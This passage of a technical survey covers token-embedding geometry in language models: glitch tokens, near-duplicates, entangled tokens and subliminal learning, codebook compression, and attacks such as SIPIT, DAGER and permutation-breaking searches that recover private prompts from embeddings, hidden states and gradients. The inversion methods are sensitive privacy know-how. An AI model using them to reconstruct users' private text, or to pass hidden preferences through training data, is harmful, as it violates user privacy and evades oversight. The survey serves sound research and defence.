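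Across their ten models, Tang and colleagues classify between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens. The 2026 audit of model repositories found near-zero rows for at most 0.25% of the vocabulary in the affected gated models, so extreme decay can't explain most of the glitch tokens. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens fail only the counting task. Spelling and counting are also hard because a token's ID doesn't show which letters it contains, a problem that has little to do with collapsed rows.

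In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token in three models with tokens for its single characters or bytes, so that its own row no longer entered the model. This fixed only 48% to 54% of the tokens. Choosing the best split for each token separately fixed 85% to 89%. The way a model receives a string clearly affects the result, but a successful repair doesn't prove that the original row was poorly trained, because splitting a word also makes it easier to spell.

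Many of the glitch tokens that Li and colleagues count are not rare. They make up more than 2% of the text in three widely used collections of instructions and chats, and 6.7% in one of them. Glitch tokens also vary between models with the same tokenizer. Llama2-7b-chat and Llama2-13b-chat share 1,070 of them, or about a third, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 share 1,827, or about 65%.

The methods agree better on severely under-trained tokens. Miyashita scores each token using only the output table. For GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest scores belong to reserved IDs without text, followed by a dense group of Chinese gambling advertisements. Land and Bartolo had found similar advertisements among the problematic tokens of GPT-4o in 2024. Miyashita has not yet measured how many of his candidates cause failures.

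His score is closely related to row length. It adds up the absolute values of a row's coordinates after rotating the axes, so halving the row halves the score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a large group of tokens has almost exactly the same minimum score, about 3.01. Miyashita suggests their rows all point in the same direction. Equal scores don't establish this, since the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same sum but point in different directions. The distances between these tokens' rows would show whether they nearly coincide, and a swap test would show whether the model treats the tokens as the same. All four surveys in the table test tokens one at a time, so their results can't show whether any two failing tokens are interchangeable.

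## How close the vectors of commonly used tokens come

Frequent tokens stay far from collision, even when they are forms of the same word. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, trained a small model in which pairs such as "now" and "Now" had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with this similarity are about 1.1 times that length apart. To come within a millionth of that length, they would need a similarity above 0.9999999999995. Even with moderate similarity, a model can transfer some of what it learns about one form to another, and raising one token's score can raise the scores of its neighbours.

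### Several rows for one word

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a word has one token for the start of a text and another for the middle of a sentence. Including capitalization, Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six forms of a word, such as "the", "The" and "THE", each with and without a leading space. OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer has whole tokens for 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of them in all six. For another 5,178 words, only one of the two spacings is a single token. For example, " together" is one token, but without the space the tokenizer splits it into "to" and "gether".

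Schäfer and colleagues call two tokens near-duplicates if they differ only in spacing, capitalization or a plural "s". By this definition, near-duplicates make up 35% of Llama 2's vocabulary, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's.

### Copies with exactly the same meaning

To measure how much duplication harms a model, Schäfer and colleagues first gave each of 16,000 tokens a perfect duplicate with its own ID and embedding row. They chose at random between the original and the duplicate at every occurrence in the training text, which was 1.2 billion tokens of books, and trained a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2 on the result.

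An ideal model would treat the two copies of a token identically, and equal rows would achieve this. But the copies' input rows, which started at random, reached an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8. Two rows of equal length with this similarity are about 0.63 times that length apart. Frequent tokens had more similar copies because they received more updates.

The model could use the originals and copies interchangeably despite this distance. Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with the embedding rows frozen and only the original tokens in the input. Its accuracy was then 71% on both the originals and the copies. Training had evidently made the later layers insensitive to most of the difference between the rows.

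Duplication still made training less efficient. To compare the models fairly, Schäfer and colleagues added the probabilities of the two copies before computing perplexity. Perplexity was 22.7 with duplicates and 21.9 without. A model without duplicates reached 22.6 with 85% of the data, so training with duplicates takes about 17% more data to reach the same perplexity. With half the data, the model without duplicates reached only 25.3, so the model with duplicates must have transferred much of what it learned from one copy to the other. A model three times as large gave a similar result.

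In another run, the researchers duplicated only half the vocabulary. Predictions got worse for all tokens, but by about 50% more for the duplicated ones, and rare tokens were affected most. This is probably because each copy's output row is the correct answer only half as often, which matters more for tokens that already occur rarely.

If natural near-duplicates behaved like these copies, a vocabulary with 40% near-duplicates would reduce data efficiency by up to 10%.

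### Merging natural forms

Natural near-duplicates, such as the capitalized and lowercase forms of a word, don't behave like perfect copies. When Schäfer and colleagues gave such forms a single shared token, perplexity rose. They then added learned vectors to the input so the model could tell the forms apart again. One vector marked every word capitalized in the original text, and separate vectors marked spacing and plurals.

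| Forms merged | Tokens merged | Separate rows | Merged | Merged, with extra vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | about 10% | 21.80 | 22.14 | 21.92 |
| Capitals | about 12% | 21.50 | 21.87 | 21.45 |
| Plurals | about 8% | 21.56 | 21.82 | 21.59 |
| All three | about 29% | 20.99 | 22.08 | 21.15 |

Merging tokens that differ only by a leading space hurts performance because they carry different information. The token " he" is usually the pronoun, but "he" can be the end of "breathe". On the output side, a single row has to produce high scores in the contexts of both forms. The extra vector restores most of the lost information on the input side, but it adds the same difference to every pair, whereas real pairs differ in many ways.

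The perplexity of 20.99 in the last row of the table may be too low, because training the unmerged model on 5% less data raised perplexity by 0.57 in that row but by about 0.2 in the first three. If the true value is closer to 21.4, merging all three kinds with extra vectors improved the model slightly.

Land and Meister tested a way to share embedding rows without losing information. Their tokenizer marks the boundaries of each word instead of attaching the space, so a word keeps the same token whether or not a space precedes it. A variant also uses codes for capitals. They trained models with 298 million parameters, with three runs per setting, and measured prediction error in bits per byte. The best marker scheme with BPE reduced the error by about 1.0% in English and 1.5% in Russian, but no scheme helped in Korean.

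Duplication alone can't explain this pattern. Tokens with a twin that differs only by a leading space made up 39% of the ordinary Korean vocabulary, compared with 25% of the English and 19% of the Russian. Korean therefore had the most duplicates to remove, but it gained nothing. The markers also encode a fragment's position within a word, and Land and Meister couldn't separate the effect of this information from the effect of sharing rows.

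### What an irregular neighbourhood means

Cosine similarity compares two tokens at a time, whereas Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, study how the other tokens are arranged around a given one. They count the tokens within a distance r of it as r increases. On a manifold, which is a smooth surface with a fixed number of dimensions d, the count grows roughly as rᵈ while r is small enough that the surface is nearly flat within that distance. A plot of the count against r on logarithmic scales is then roughly a straight line with slope d.

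Suppose the points lie on a thread and on a sheet of paper attached to it. Around a point on the thread, doubling r at first doubles the count, so the slope is 1. Once r is large enough to reach the sheet, the count grows faster and the slope rises. The thread and sheet together don't form a single manifold, because the thread has one dimension and the sheet has two.

If the slope changes by a statistically significant amount near a token, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis there. If the slope increases with distance, the test also rejects Robinson and colleagues' weaker fiber bundle hypothesis, which allows the slope only to fall with distance, as it does on a long ribbon that looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away.

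The table shows how many tokens led to a rejection. The last column adds the tests at small and large distances.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

The slope can change even when the points on the thread and the sheet are all well separated, so a rejection is not evidence of a collision. In GPT-2, the illustrated changes of slope near the tokens "$" and "¢" occur at distances of about 3.8 to 4.0, roughly four million times the 10⁻⁶ tolerance for a near-collision. The theory behind the test also assumes that each token has its own point. A duplicate would hardly affect the result anyway, since it would only raise a count of 1,000 neighbours to 1,001.

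The number of irregular tokens is uncertain. Robinson and colleagues use a significance level of 0.001. Applied to each token separately, that level would produce about 50 false rejections among 50,257 tokens and 32 among 32,016, which is close to the counts for the manifold test. They state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If the counts use the same correction, chance doesn't explain them, but it is unclear whether they do. The smallest p-value in each model is between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, which would be significant either way.

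Many irregular tokens are word fragments or tokens that begin a word. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities, as with "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. They also predict that prompts with irregular tokens give less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future experiments.

### How raising one score raises another

In the output table, closeness has a direct effect on predictions. Suppose a model raises the score of token a by adding a multiple of a's output row to the hidden state, so that h becomes h + sU[a]. The score of a rises by s‖U[a]‖², and that of b by s U[a] · U[b]. The second increase divided by the first is

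(‖U[b]‖ / ‖U[a]‖) cos θ

where θ is the angle between the rows. If the rows have equal lengths, this ratio is their cosine similarity. At a similarity of 0.4, raising a's score by 5 raises b's by 2, which makes b about seven times as probable relative to a token whose row is at right angles to a's.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, explains this through entangled tokens, which are tokens with linked probabilities. In this account, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers, such as "087", so those numbers occur more often in the training data. As the second model learns to produce them, it also becomes more likely to say "owl".

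In a test of the reverse link, from number to animal, telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loves the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on numbers had worked for 7. For most animals, the linked numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals. Removing numbers with a probability below 5% from the data cut the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%, so improbable numbers account for only part of the effect.

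### Does a small space force tokens to overlap?

Zur and colleagues attribute entanglement to the softmax bottleneck. A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its output rows can't all be at right angles to each other. A reader of *It's Owl in the Numbers* on the forum LessWrong objected that vectors in high dimensions can still be almost at right angles.

A short calculation supports the objection. Take V rows of length 1 in d dimensions and form the table of all their dot products. This table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to V, so the sum of its squared entries is at least V²/d. Subtracting the V entries that compare a row with itself leaves an average squared cosine similarity of at least

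(V − d) / (d(V − 1))

Qwen2.5-7B has 152,064 rows of 3,584 numbers, so the square root of this bound is about 0.017. The lack of space therefore forces only a tiny overlap between a typical pair of rows. If another token's row has a similarity of 0.017 to the row for "owl", raising the score of "owl" by 10 raises the other token's score by 0.17 and its relative probability by less than a fifth. Any much stronger similarity must come from how training arranges the rows.

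Readers also pointed out that the post never measured the similarity between the output rows of "owl" and "087". Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so neither "087" nor "23" has its own row. The prompting experiment is indirect evidence because a number in the prompt acts through its input rows and the attention layers. In the original study of subliminal learning, rearranging the numbers in the training data made the transfer much weaker, although their order should matter little if individual numbers carried the preference.

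### Later tests of entanglement

*Was it owl a dream*, a forum post about one night of experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, examines numbers supposedly linked to animals layer by layer. When a prompt told the model to like an animal, the resulting increase in the animal's score grew through the layers, but the scores of the linked numbers stayed almost flat. Changes in the numbers' final scores depended mostly on the animal and little on the number. For "peacock", the scores of the most affected numbers all rose by about 9, while for "octopus" even the largest change was slightly negative. The linked numbers may therefore just be the ones that scored highest in a noisy distribution. The post's author calls the results inconclusive.

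*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) reports an effect of similarity between output rows in Pythia-410M. A student model learned to favour the word "seven" from a teacher that favoured it, although the training loss excluded that word. Other tokens' scores tended to rise more the closer their output rows were to that of "seven", with a rank correlation of 0.44, and "eight", "nine" and "six" were among those that rose most. Making the row of "seven" perpendicular to its closest neighbours reduced the word's probability from about 0.5 to below 0.001, while the same operation with random directions had no effect. The transfer in this setting therefore required similarity between output rows.

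The neighbours in this experiment are related words, not accidental pairs such as the word "owl" and a number. Two separately trained versions of Pythia-410M also share, on average, about 32 of a token's 40 nearest output rows. Random crowding would produce different neighbours in each run, so this overlap is further evidence that the closeness comes from the training text.

Madl also tested digit preferences passed on through number sequences. The preferred digit's average probability rose from about 0.00015 to 0.017, and separating its row from those of other numbers removed the effect. Similar rows therefore play a part here too, but Madl doesn't claim they are the main cause.

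*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports mixed evidence for preferences among the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly. But when the researchers masked divergence tokens, the places in the data where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens, the effect shrank to a quarter of its size, within the range of noise.

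Whether subliminal learning occurs also depends on the fine-tuning method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that it is typically absent when training updates all of a model's weights. It can become strong with explicit penalties on the updates or with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the updates to a small number of directions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the phenomenon to LoRA itself. Full fine-tuning and LoRA start from the same output rows, so entanglement between those rows can't by itself explain why LoRA can transfer the preference when full fine-tuning usually doesn't.

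### Tables that share storage

Some embedding tables save memory by making tokens share numbers, and whether tokens collide exactly then depends on the design. The simplest method is hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each token to one row of a smaller table. If 128,256 tokens share 10,000 rows at random, about 820,000 pairs of tokens have the same vector. If the model instead joins the results from two tables with independent formulas, only about 82 pairs do, because a pair has to match in both tables. With three tables, even one collision is unlikely.

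Codebooks let pieces of vectors share storage because they are similar, not by chance. *CARVQ* (Gou, Byun and colleagues, 2025) cuts the rows of a trained table into pieces of eight numbers and sorts the pieces into groups of 1,024. Each group has a codebook of 16 typical pieces, and the compressed table replaces each original piece with the number of the typical piece closest to it. A second codebook then approximates the remaining error, and further codebooks can refine the result.

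For example, the rows (0.31, −0.12) and (0.29, −0.09) collide if (0.3, −0.1) is the closest entry to both in the first codebook. Their residuals are (0.01, −0.02) and (−0.01, 0.01). If the second codebook contains (0.01, −0.015) and (−0.01, 0.015), the reconstructed rows are (0.31, −0.115) and (0.29, −0.085), which are distinct again. If both residuals have the same closest entry, the reconstructed rows remain equal.

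An embedding row in Llama-3.2-1B has 256 pieces, so with two rounds, two tokens normally collide only if they match in all 512 choices. Such a match is practically impossible for ordinary words, even for different forms of the same word. Unused rows that weight decay has shrunk almost to zero can collide more easily, because their pieces are nearly identical and are assigned the same entries whenever they use the same codebooks.

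CARVQ adds a correction that can give tokens with the same codebook entries different vectors. Each token keeps a short vector of its own, which a small neural network expands to full length and adds to the codebook result. The correction doesn't guarantee different vectors, since the network can map different short vectors to the same output. Training also fits the correction to reproduce the original table, so it does little to separate rows that were almost equal there.

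The table compares perplexity on Wikipedia text for CARVQ and for plain rounding of the embedding numbers.

| Model | Original, 16 bits | Rounded to 2 bits | CARVQ, about 2.4 bits | CARVQ, 1.6 to 1.7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 181 | 10.81 | 14.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 8.65 | 6.55 | 7.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.85 | 7.44 | 6.87 | 6.91 |

The correction accounts for only about 0.16 bits per number. Low perplexity shows that common tokens remain usable after compression, but collisions between rare tokens would barely affect it because those tokens seldom appear in the test text.

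## Recovering tokens from embeddings, hidden states and gradients

An attacker who knows a model's weights can often recover text from its vectors. The attacker computes the vector each candidate token would produce and keeps the candidate that matches. This works on embeddings, hidden states from deeper layers and, with a different kind of test, gradients. If two tokens have identical rows in the input embedding matrix, the attacker learns that one of them occurred but not which.

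### What the attacker sees

In split inference, the user's device looks up the embeddings and a server runs the rest of the model, so the server receives vectors instead of text. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator follows the agreed procedure but tries to work out the text. An attacker may also get hidden states from a deeper layer, for example through a leaked cache or because several companies each run part of the model. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model. Each client computes gradients on its own text and sends only those to a central server.

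| Setting | What the attacker sees | What the attacker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Split inference | One embedding per token | The rows of the public input table |
| Deeper layer | One hidden state per position | States computed for each candidate token |
| Federated learning | Gradients for a whole batch of texts | Candidate embeddings, tested one by one |

In all three settings, the attacker is assumed to know the weights and the tokenizer. Recovering a whole text from a single vector that summarizes it is a different problem, and attackers usually train a separate model to do it. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao et al., 2026) cites one such attack, Vec2Text, which reconstructed up to 92% of a 32-token input.

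### Finding the nearest row

Nearest-neighbour inversion compares a received vector with every row of the input table and returns the token whose row is closest. If the model adds position vectors, as GPT-2 does, the attacker first subtracts the one for that position. Searching Llama 3 8B's table takes about 525 million multiplications per token, which a graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second.

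If the server receives exact copies of the rows, each copy is at distance zero from the right row, and only an identical row can tie with it. Even the 250 shrunken rows in OLMoE-1B-7B offer no protection then. Yukhimchuk and colleagues use cosine similarity instead of distance, so their version can't separate rows that differ only in length.

The client may also have fine-tuned the model privately, so its embedding rows differ from the public ones. Yukhimchuk and colleagues ran tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B models fine-tuned on biomedical texts. They report that, without a defence, the true token was among the attacker's ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. They consider the attack highly effective, though an attacker with the client's exact table would do much better.

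How large a difference can the attack tolerate? Suppose the client's token is u and the server receives x = E[u] + n, where n is a disturbance such as noise, a rounding error or a change from fine-tuning. Let m be the distance from E[u] to the closest other row. If n is shorter than m/2, nearest-neighbour inversion always returns u. For any other token v, the triangle inequality gives

‖x − E[v]‖ ≥ ‖E[u] − E[v]‖ − ‖n‖ > m − m/2 = m/2 > ‖n‖ = ‖x − E[u]‖

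so x is closer to E[u] than to E[v]. No larger limit would work for every disturbance, because one of length m/2 that points straight at the closest row puts x halfway between the two.

The limit differs for each token. A table with two equal rows has a separation margin of zero, but that affects only the two tokens involved. In GPT-J, two ordinary rows are typically about 1.4 apart, so confusing them takes a disturbance of at least 0.7. If two rows near the table's average are 0.08 apart, a disturbance of 0.04 is enough.

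### Why long noise may not hide a token

A disturbance longer than m/2 causes an error only if it points in an unlucky direction. Let w = E[v] − E[u] be the step from the true row to a wrong one, and D its length. The wrong row is closer to x when

‖n − w‖² < ‖n‖², which simplifies to n · w / D > D/2

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the part of the noise that points from the true row towards the wrong one. Noise at right angles to this direction adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it doesn't affect which row is closer.

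Now suppose the client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate. The part of the noise along any fixed direction is then also normally distributed with standard deviation s. The probability that the wrong row is closer is therefore

Q(D/2s)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

The noise adds up over all coordinates, so in 4,096 dimensions its total length is about √4,096 · s = 64s. The table shows what this means for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens if every wrong row is at distance 1 from the true one.

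| s | Length of the noise | Chance that a given wrong row is closer | Average number of wrong rows that are closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.6% | 800 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 16% | 20,300 |

At s = 0.1, the noise is more than six times as long as the distance between the rows, yet the attacker still recovers the token at least 96% of the time. This is because only about 1/4,096 of the noise's squared length lies along the line to any particular wrong row. At s = 0.2, the nearest row is usually wrong, but the true token ranks about 800th on average, so the attacker still learns a good deal about it.

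Noise too weak to hide ordinary tokens can still hide which of two tokens with very close embeddings was used. GPT-J's rows also have 4,096 numbers. At s = 0.02, the noise has a length of about 1.3, and the chance of confusing two rows 1.4 apart is practically zero. The chance is 2.3% for two rows 0.08 apart and almost exactly 50% for two rows 10⁻⁶ apart.

### Recovering a prompt from deeper hidden states

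A hidden state depends on all the text up to its position, so the attacker can't use one precomputed table for every position. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, instead computes new candidates at each position. It can work from left to right because, in most language models, later tokens don't affect earlier states.

Suppose the text is "dogs sleep" and the attacker has the hidden state at each position after the fifth layer. SIPIT first runs single tokens through five layers until one produces the first observed state, which identifies "dogs". It then appends candidates to "dogs" until the state at the second position matches, which identifies "sleep". Each recovered token is added to the known prefix for the next step.

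Recovering a text of T tokens one token at a time takes at most T · V trials, where V is the vocabulary size, while guessing the whole text at once could take Vᵀ. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, these maximums are about one million and 10⁹⁴ trials.

The half-distance rule applies here too, with candidate states in place of rows. For a given prefix, let Δ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. If the error in each observed state is below Δ/2 for its prefix, SIPIT recovers the whole text. By the theorem that different prompts almost surely have different states, Δ is almost surely above zero, but it may be small. Δ changes with the prefix, so the attacker can't compute it once for the whole model.

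In practice, SIPIT accepts the first candidate within a chosen tolerance of the observed state. The tolerance must be larger than the error, or the algorithm rejects the true token. It must also be smaller than Δ minus the error, or a wrong token might pass. Such a tolerance exists only if the error is below Δ/2.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ninety prompts were meaningful sentences and ten were random tokens. SIPIT recovered every token. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to choose which candidate to try next, and 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. HardPrompts, an older method that searches for prompts with gradients, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none of the prompts.

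They also ran SIPIT on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, using 50 prompts of 10 tokens. It again recovered every token, trying on average about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position (roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama). Nikolaou and colleagues take this as evidence that the method tolerates quantization noise. That holds only if the attacker computed the candidate states with the original weights, because states computed with the victim's 4-bit model would match without any noise to tolerate.

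SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position of one layer. In principle the state at the last position alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. An attacker with only that state can't confirm the first token before guessing the second, so the search can't proceed one token at a time.

### Using likely words to speed up the search

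Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, describe a similar search that uses the attacked model to rank candidates for the next token and tries the most probable first. This cuts the average number of trials per position from half the vocabulary to about 100, so a 50-token prompt can be recovered in around two minutes.

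They tested the attack on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six depths in two models. It recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma-2-2B-IT, and between 99.7% and 100% of the prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the layer. An earlier attack that they cite used a network trained to translate hidden states back into text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged about 60% near the last layers of two other models.

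The rare failures occurred mainly around newlines, hyphens and accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". The ranking put a wrong token first, and its state was close enough to pass the threshold, so the attack accepted it before reaching the right token. These weren't true collisions. The right token usually matched better, so a search of the whole vocabulary would have found it. Most of the closest prompts in the collision search by Nikolaou and colleagues also differed only in newlines.

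The published algorithm for this attack scores the whole vocabulary only when no candidate passes the threshold, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that it must always do so before it picks a token. The more important difference is that SIPIT has a proof of exact recovery when errors are small enough.

Quantization affected the two attacks differently. Thomas and colleagues measured success by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared by the original and the reconstruction, and is 1 for a perfect match. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.89 with 8-bit weights and 0.88 with 4-bit weights, even at the most vulnerable layer. Their prompts were longer than those in the SIPIT test, and the two tests used different models and acceptance rules, so the results don't contradict each other.

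### Shuffled hidden states

Some private inference systems reveal hidden states only after shuffling them. *PermLLM* (2024) argues that this is secure because there are too many possible orders to try. One kind of shuffled data has more than 32! possible orders, or about 2¹¹⁷.

The attack by Thomas and colleagues compares states without trying to undo the shuffling. If a system shuffles the numbers within each state, the attacker sorts both the observed and the candidate state before comparing them. For example, the vector (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) and its shuffled version (0.7, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7). If the system also shuffles the positions, the attacker compares each candidate with all the states that remain unmatched. Only the first token's state is independent of the other tokens, so the attacker finds it first and then continues as before.

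Sorting can create new collisions, because (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different vectors with the same sorted version. The attack still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of the prompts exactly with both kinds of shuffling, so such collisions must be very rare in real hidden states. In *Hidden No More*, the conference version of the paper, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) say that the attack also works against various defences that add noise.

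Two of the shuffling schemes that the attack breaks, STIP and Centaur, rest partly on a statistical argument that a shuffled state carries less information than a single number computed from the original. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number could be enough, because the attacker only has to pick one token from a known list, which takes about 17 bits for 128,256 tokens. They haven't tested an attack that uses only a single number.

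*PermLLM* acknowledges that someone with enough computing power could match the shuffled states against all possible inputs, but says that only the user receives them, not the model's provider. The user already knows the prompt, so would learn nothing new by reconstructing it. But Thomas and colleagues show that the shuffling itself offers no real protection if anyone else gets the states.

STIP and Centaur also hide the input table from the server that runs the model. But if the model's weights are tied, the server has a shuffled copy of the same table for computing the output scores. If they are untied, the server could collect input embeddings from many requests and use them as its vocabulary.

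### Approximate recovery

Other attacks recover the text only approximately, and their mistakes can show which tokens are hard to tell apart. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) gives examples of text reconstructed from the vectors entering a deep layer. In one, "It was directed by British film maker" became "It was directs by British film maker", and "college students" became "College Students". With a quarter as many queries, the reconstruction was much worse.

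These mistakes mostly replace a word with another form of the same word, so the reconstruction keeps most of the meaning. Forms of the same word have closer embedding rows than unrelated words do, so an attack that estimates vectors only roughly should confuse them first. Running more of the model on the user's device before sending a hidden state doesn't reliably prevent any of these attacks (*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2025).

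### Testing tokens against a gradient

In federated learning, the attacker sees no vector for any individual token. The attack in *DAGER* (2024) instead uses the gradient of an attention layer's weights. The layer receives one vector per token, which form the rows of a matrix Z, and multiplies them by a weight matrix W to get Y = ZW. If L is the training loss, the gradient for W is

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Y

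Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so it lies in their span, the set of all vectors that adding and scaling them can produce. Suppose the batch has b tokens and each vector has d numbers. If b is smaller than d and ∂L/∂Y has rank b, the columns span the same space as the inputs. The attacker can then compute this space from the gradient without knowing any of the tokens.

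The attacker then computes the distance from each token's embedding to the space and keeps the tokens whose distance is below a small threshold τ. For example, if the batch consists of two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the space is the plane where the third coordinate is zero. A token with embedding (0, 0, 1) is a distance of 1 from the plane, so the attacker rules it out.

DAGER uses the second attention layer to put the tokens in order. It extends each partial text by one candidate token, runs the result through the first layer and tests whether the new state lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. As in SIPIT, each recovered prefix makes the next token easy to test.

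### Which rows create false candidates

*DAGER* proves that a random vector almost surely lies outside the span when b is smaller than d. Trained rows aren't random, however, and some kinds can pass the first test even when their tokens aren't in the batch. The cases below are derived from the geometry of the test, not from experiments, and assume a model that uses RMSNorm and adds no position vectors.

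If a row is within distance δ of a row in the batch after normalization, it is also within δ of the span, so it passes whenever δ is below τ. The span also contains every multiple of each input vector, so a row passes if it has the same direction as one in the batch, whatever its length.

Near-zero rows pass for any batch because a vector's distance from the span is never greater than its length. The unused rows in OLMoE have length at most about 10⁻⁹ even after normalization, so all 250 of these tokens would be false candidates at any practical threshold.

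A token also passes if its embedding is a sum or average of embeddings in the batch. In the example above, a token with the embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0) lies in the plane although it isn't in the batch. Similarly, a newly added token whose row is still the average of the rows for its pieces passes whenever all those pieces are in the batch.

Position vectors can have a similar effect in GPT-2. Suppose "the" occurs at positions 1 and 5 in different texts of the batch, and "film" occurs at position 5. Ignoring normalization, the vector for "film" at position 1 equals the vector for "film" at position 5, minus the one for "the" at position 5, plus the one for "the" at position 1. So it lies in the span even if no text starts with "film".

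The second layer removes most such candidates, because the first layer has already combined each token with the text before it. In a test with 32 texts and 391 tokens, the first layer's gradient left fewer than 300 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens as candidates for the first token. The second layer's gradient reduced them to the correct 32, though it can't separate tokens with equal embedding rows.

### How many tokens a gradient can reveal

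The span test also becomes less selective as the batch grows. In d dimensions, a random unit vector is typically about √(1 − b/d) from a b-dimensional subspace. In GPT-2, where d is 768, this distance is 0.70 for 391 tokens and 0.16 for 748. Once the inputs span all 768 dimensions, every token passes.

The table shows the effect for texts from a film review dataset. The scores are ROUGE-1 percentages, which measure how many single words the original and the reconstruction share.

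| Texts in the batch | GPT-2 (768 dimensions) | Llama 2 7B (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

Attackers can therefore recover larger batches from larger models. With LoRA, the limit is its rank (the number of directions it allows for updates) instead of d. At rank 256, *DAGER* still reports scores of about 95%. Models such as BERT are harder to attack because each position also depends on later ones, so the attacker can't confirm a prefix on its own. For batches of eight texts, the ROUGE-1 scores for BERT were between 37% and 74%.

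Noise in the gradient moves the true embeddings out of the span that DAGER computes, so a strict threshold rejects them and a loose one admits many wrong tokens. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no test with gradual optimization. It starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them until the resulting states lie as close as possible to the spans of the first few layers' gradients. The attacker then matches each vector to a token.

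An attacker could stay close to the span by using one correct token at every position, so closeness alone isn't enough to recover a text. For models like BERT, Kalikman and colleagues therefore also require the recovered vectors to span the directions in the gradient. For models that read from left to right, they penalize repeated first tokens. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.001 in the gradient, TIGER kept a ROUGE-1 score above 70% on such models, while DAGER's fell to nearly zero.

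### What a collision costs the attacker

Suppose tokens u and v have equal input rows. Nearest-neighbour inversion finds them equally close, SIPIT finds two candidates that match equally well, and both tokens pass DAGER's tests. The attacker knows that the token is u or v but can't tell which from these vectors.

The attacker can recover the rest of the text as easily as before. If they pick the wrong one of the two tokens, all later hidden states still match, because u and v have the same effect on them. Thomas and colleagues warn that M matches per position would make the search through N positions grow roughly as Mᴺ. Equal rows don't cause this growth, since the attacker can follow either token and get the same states. The search takes no longer, but ten positions with two candidates each leave 1,024 possible texts.

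When tokens nearly collide, the attacker may have to follow several candidates at once, because each leads to slightly different later states. Those differences can also help the attacker, since a wrong token may fit the later states less well than the right one.

Context can often settle the choice. If the client has added Gaussian noise to an embedding, the attacker's best guess is the token v with the highest value of

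log P(v) − ‖x − E[v]‖² / (2s²)

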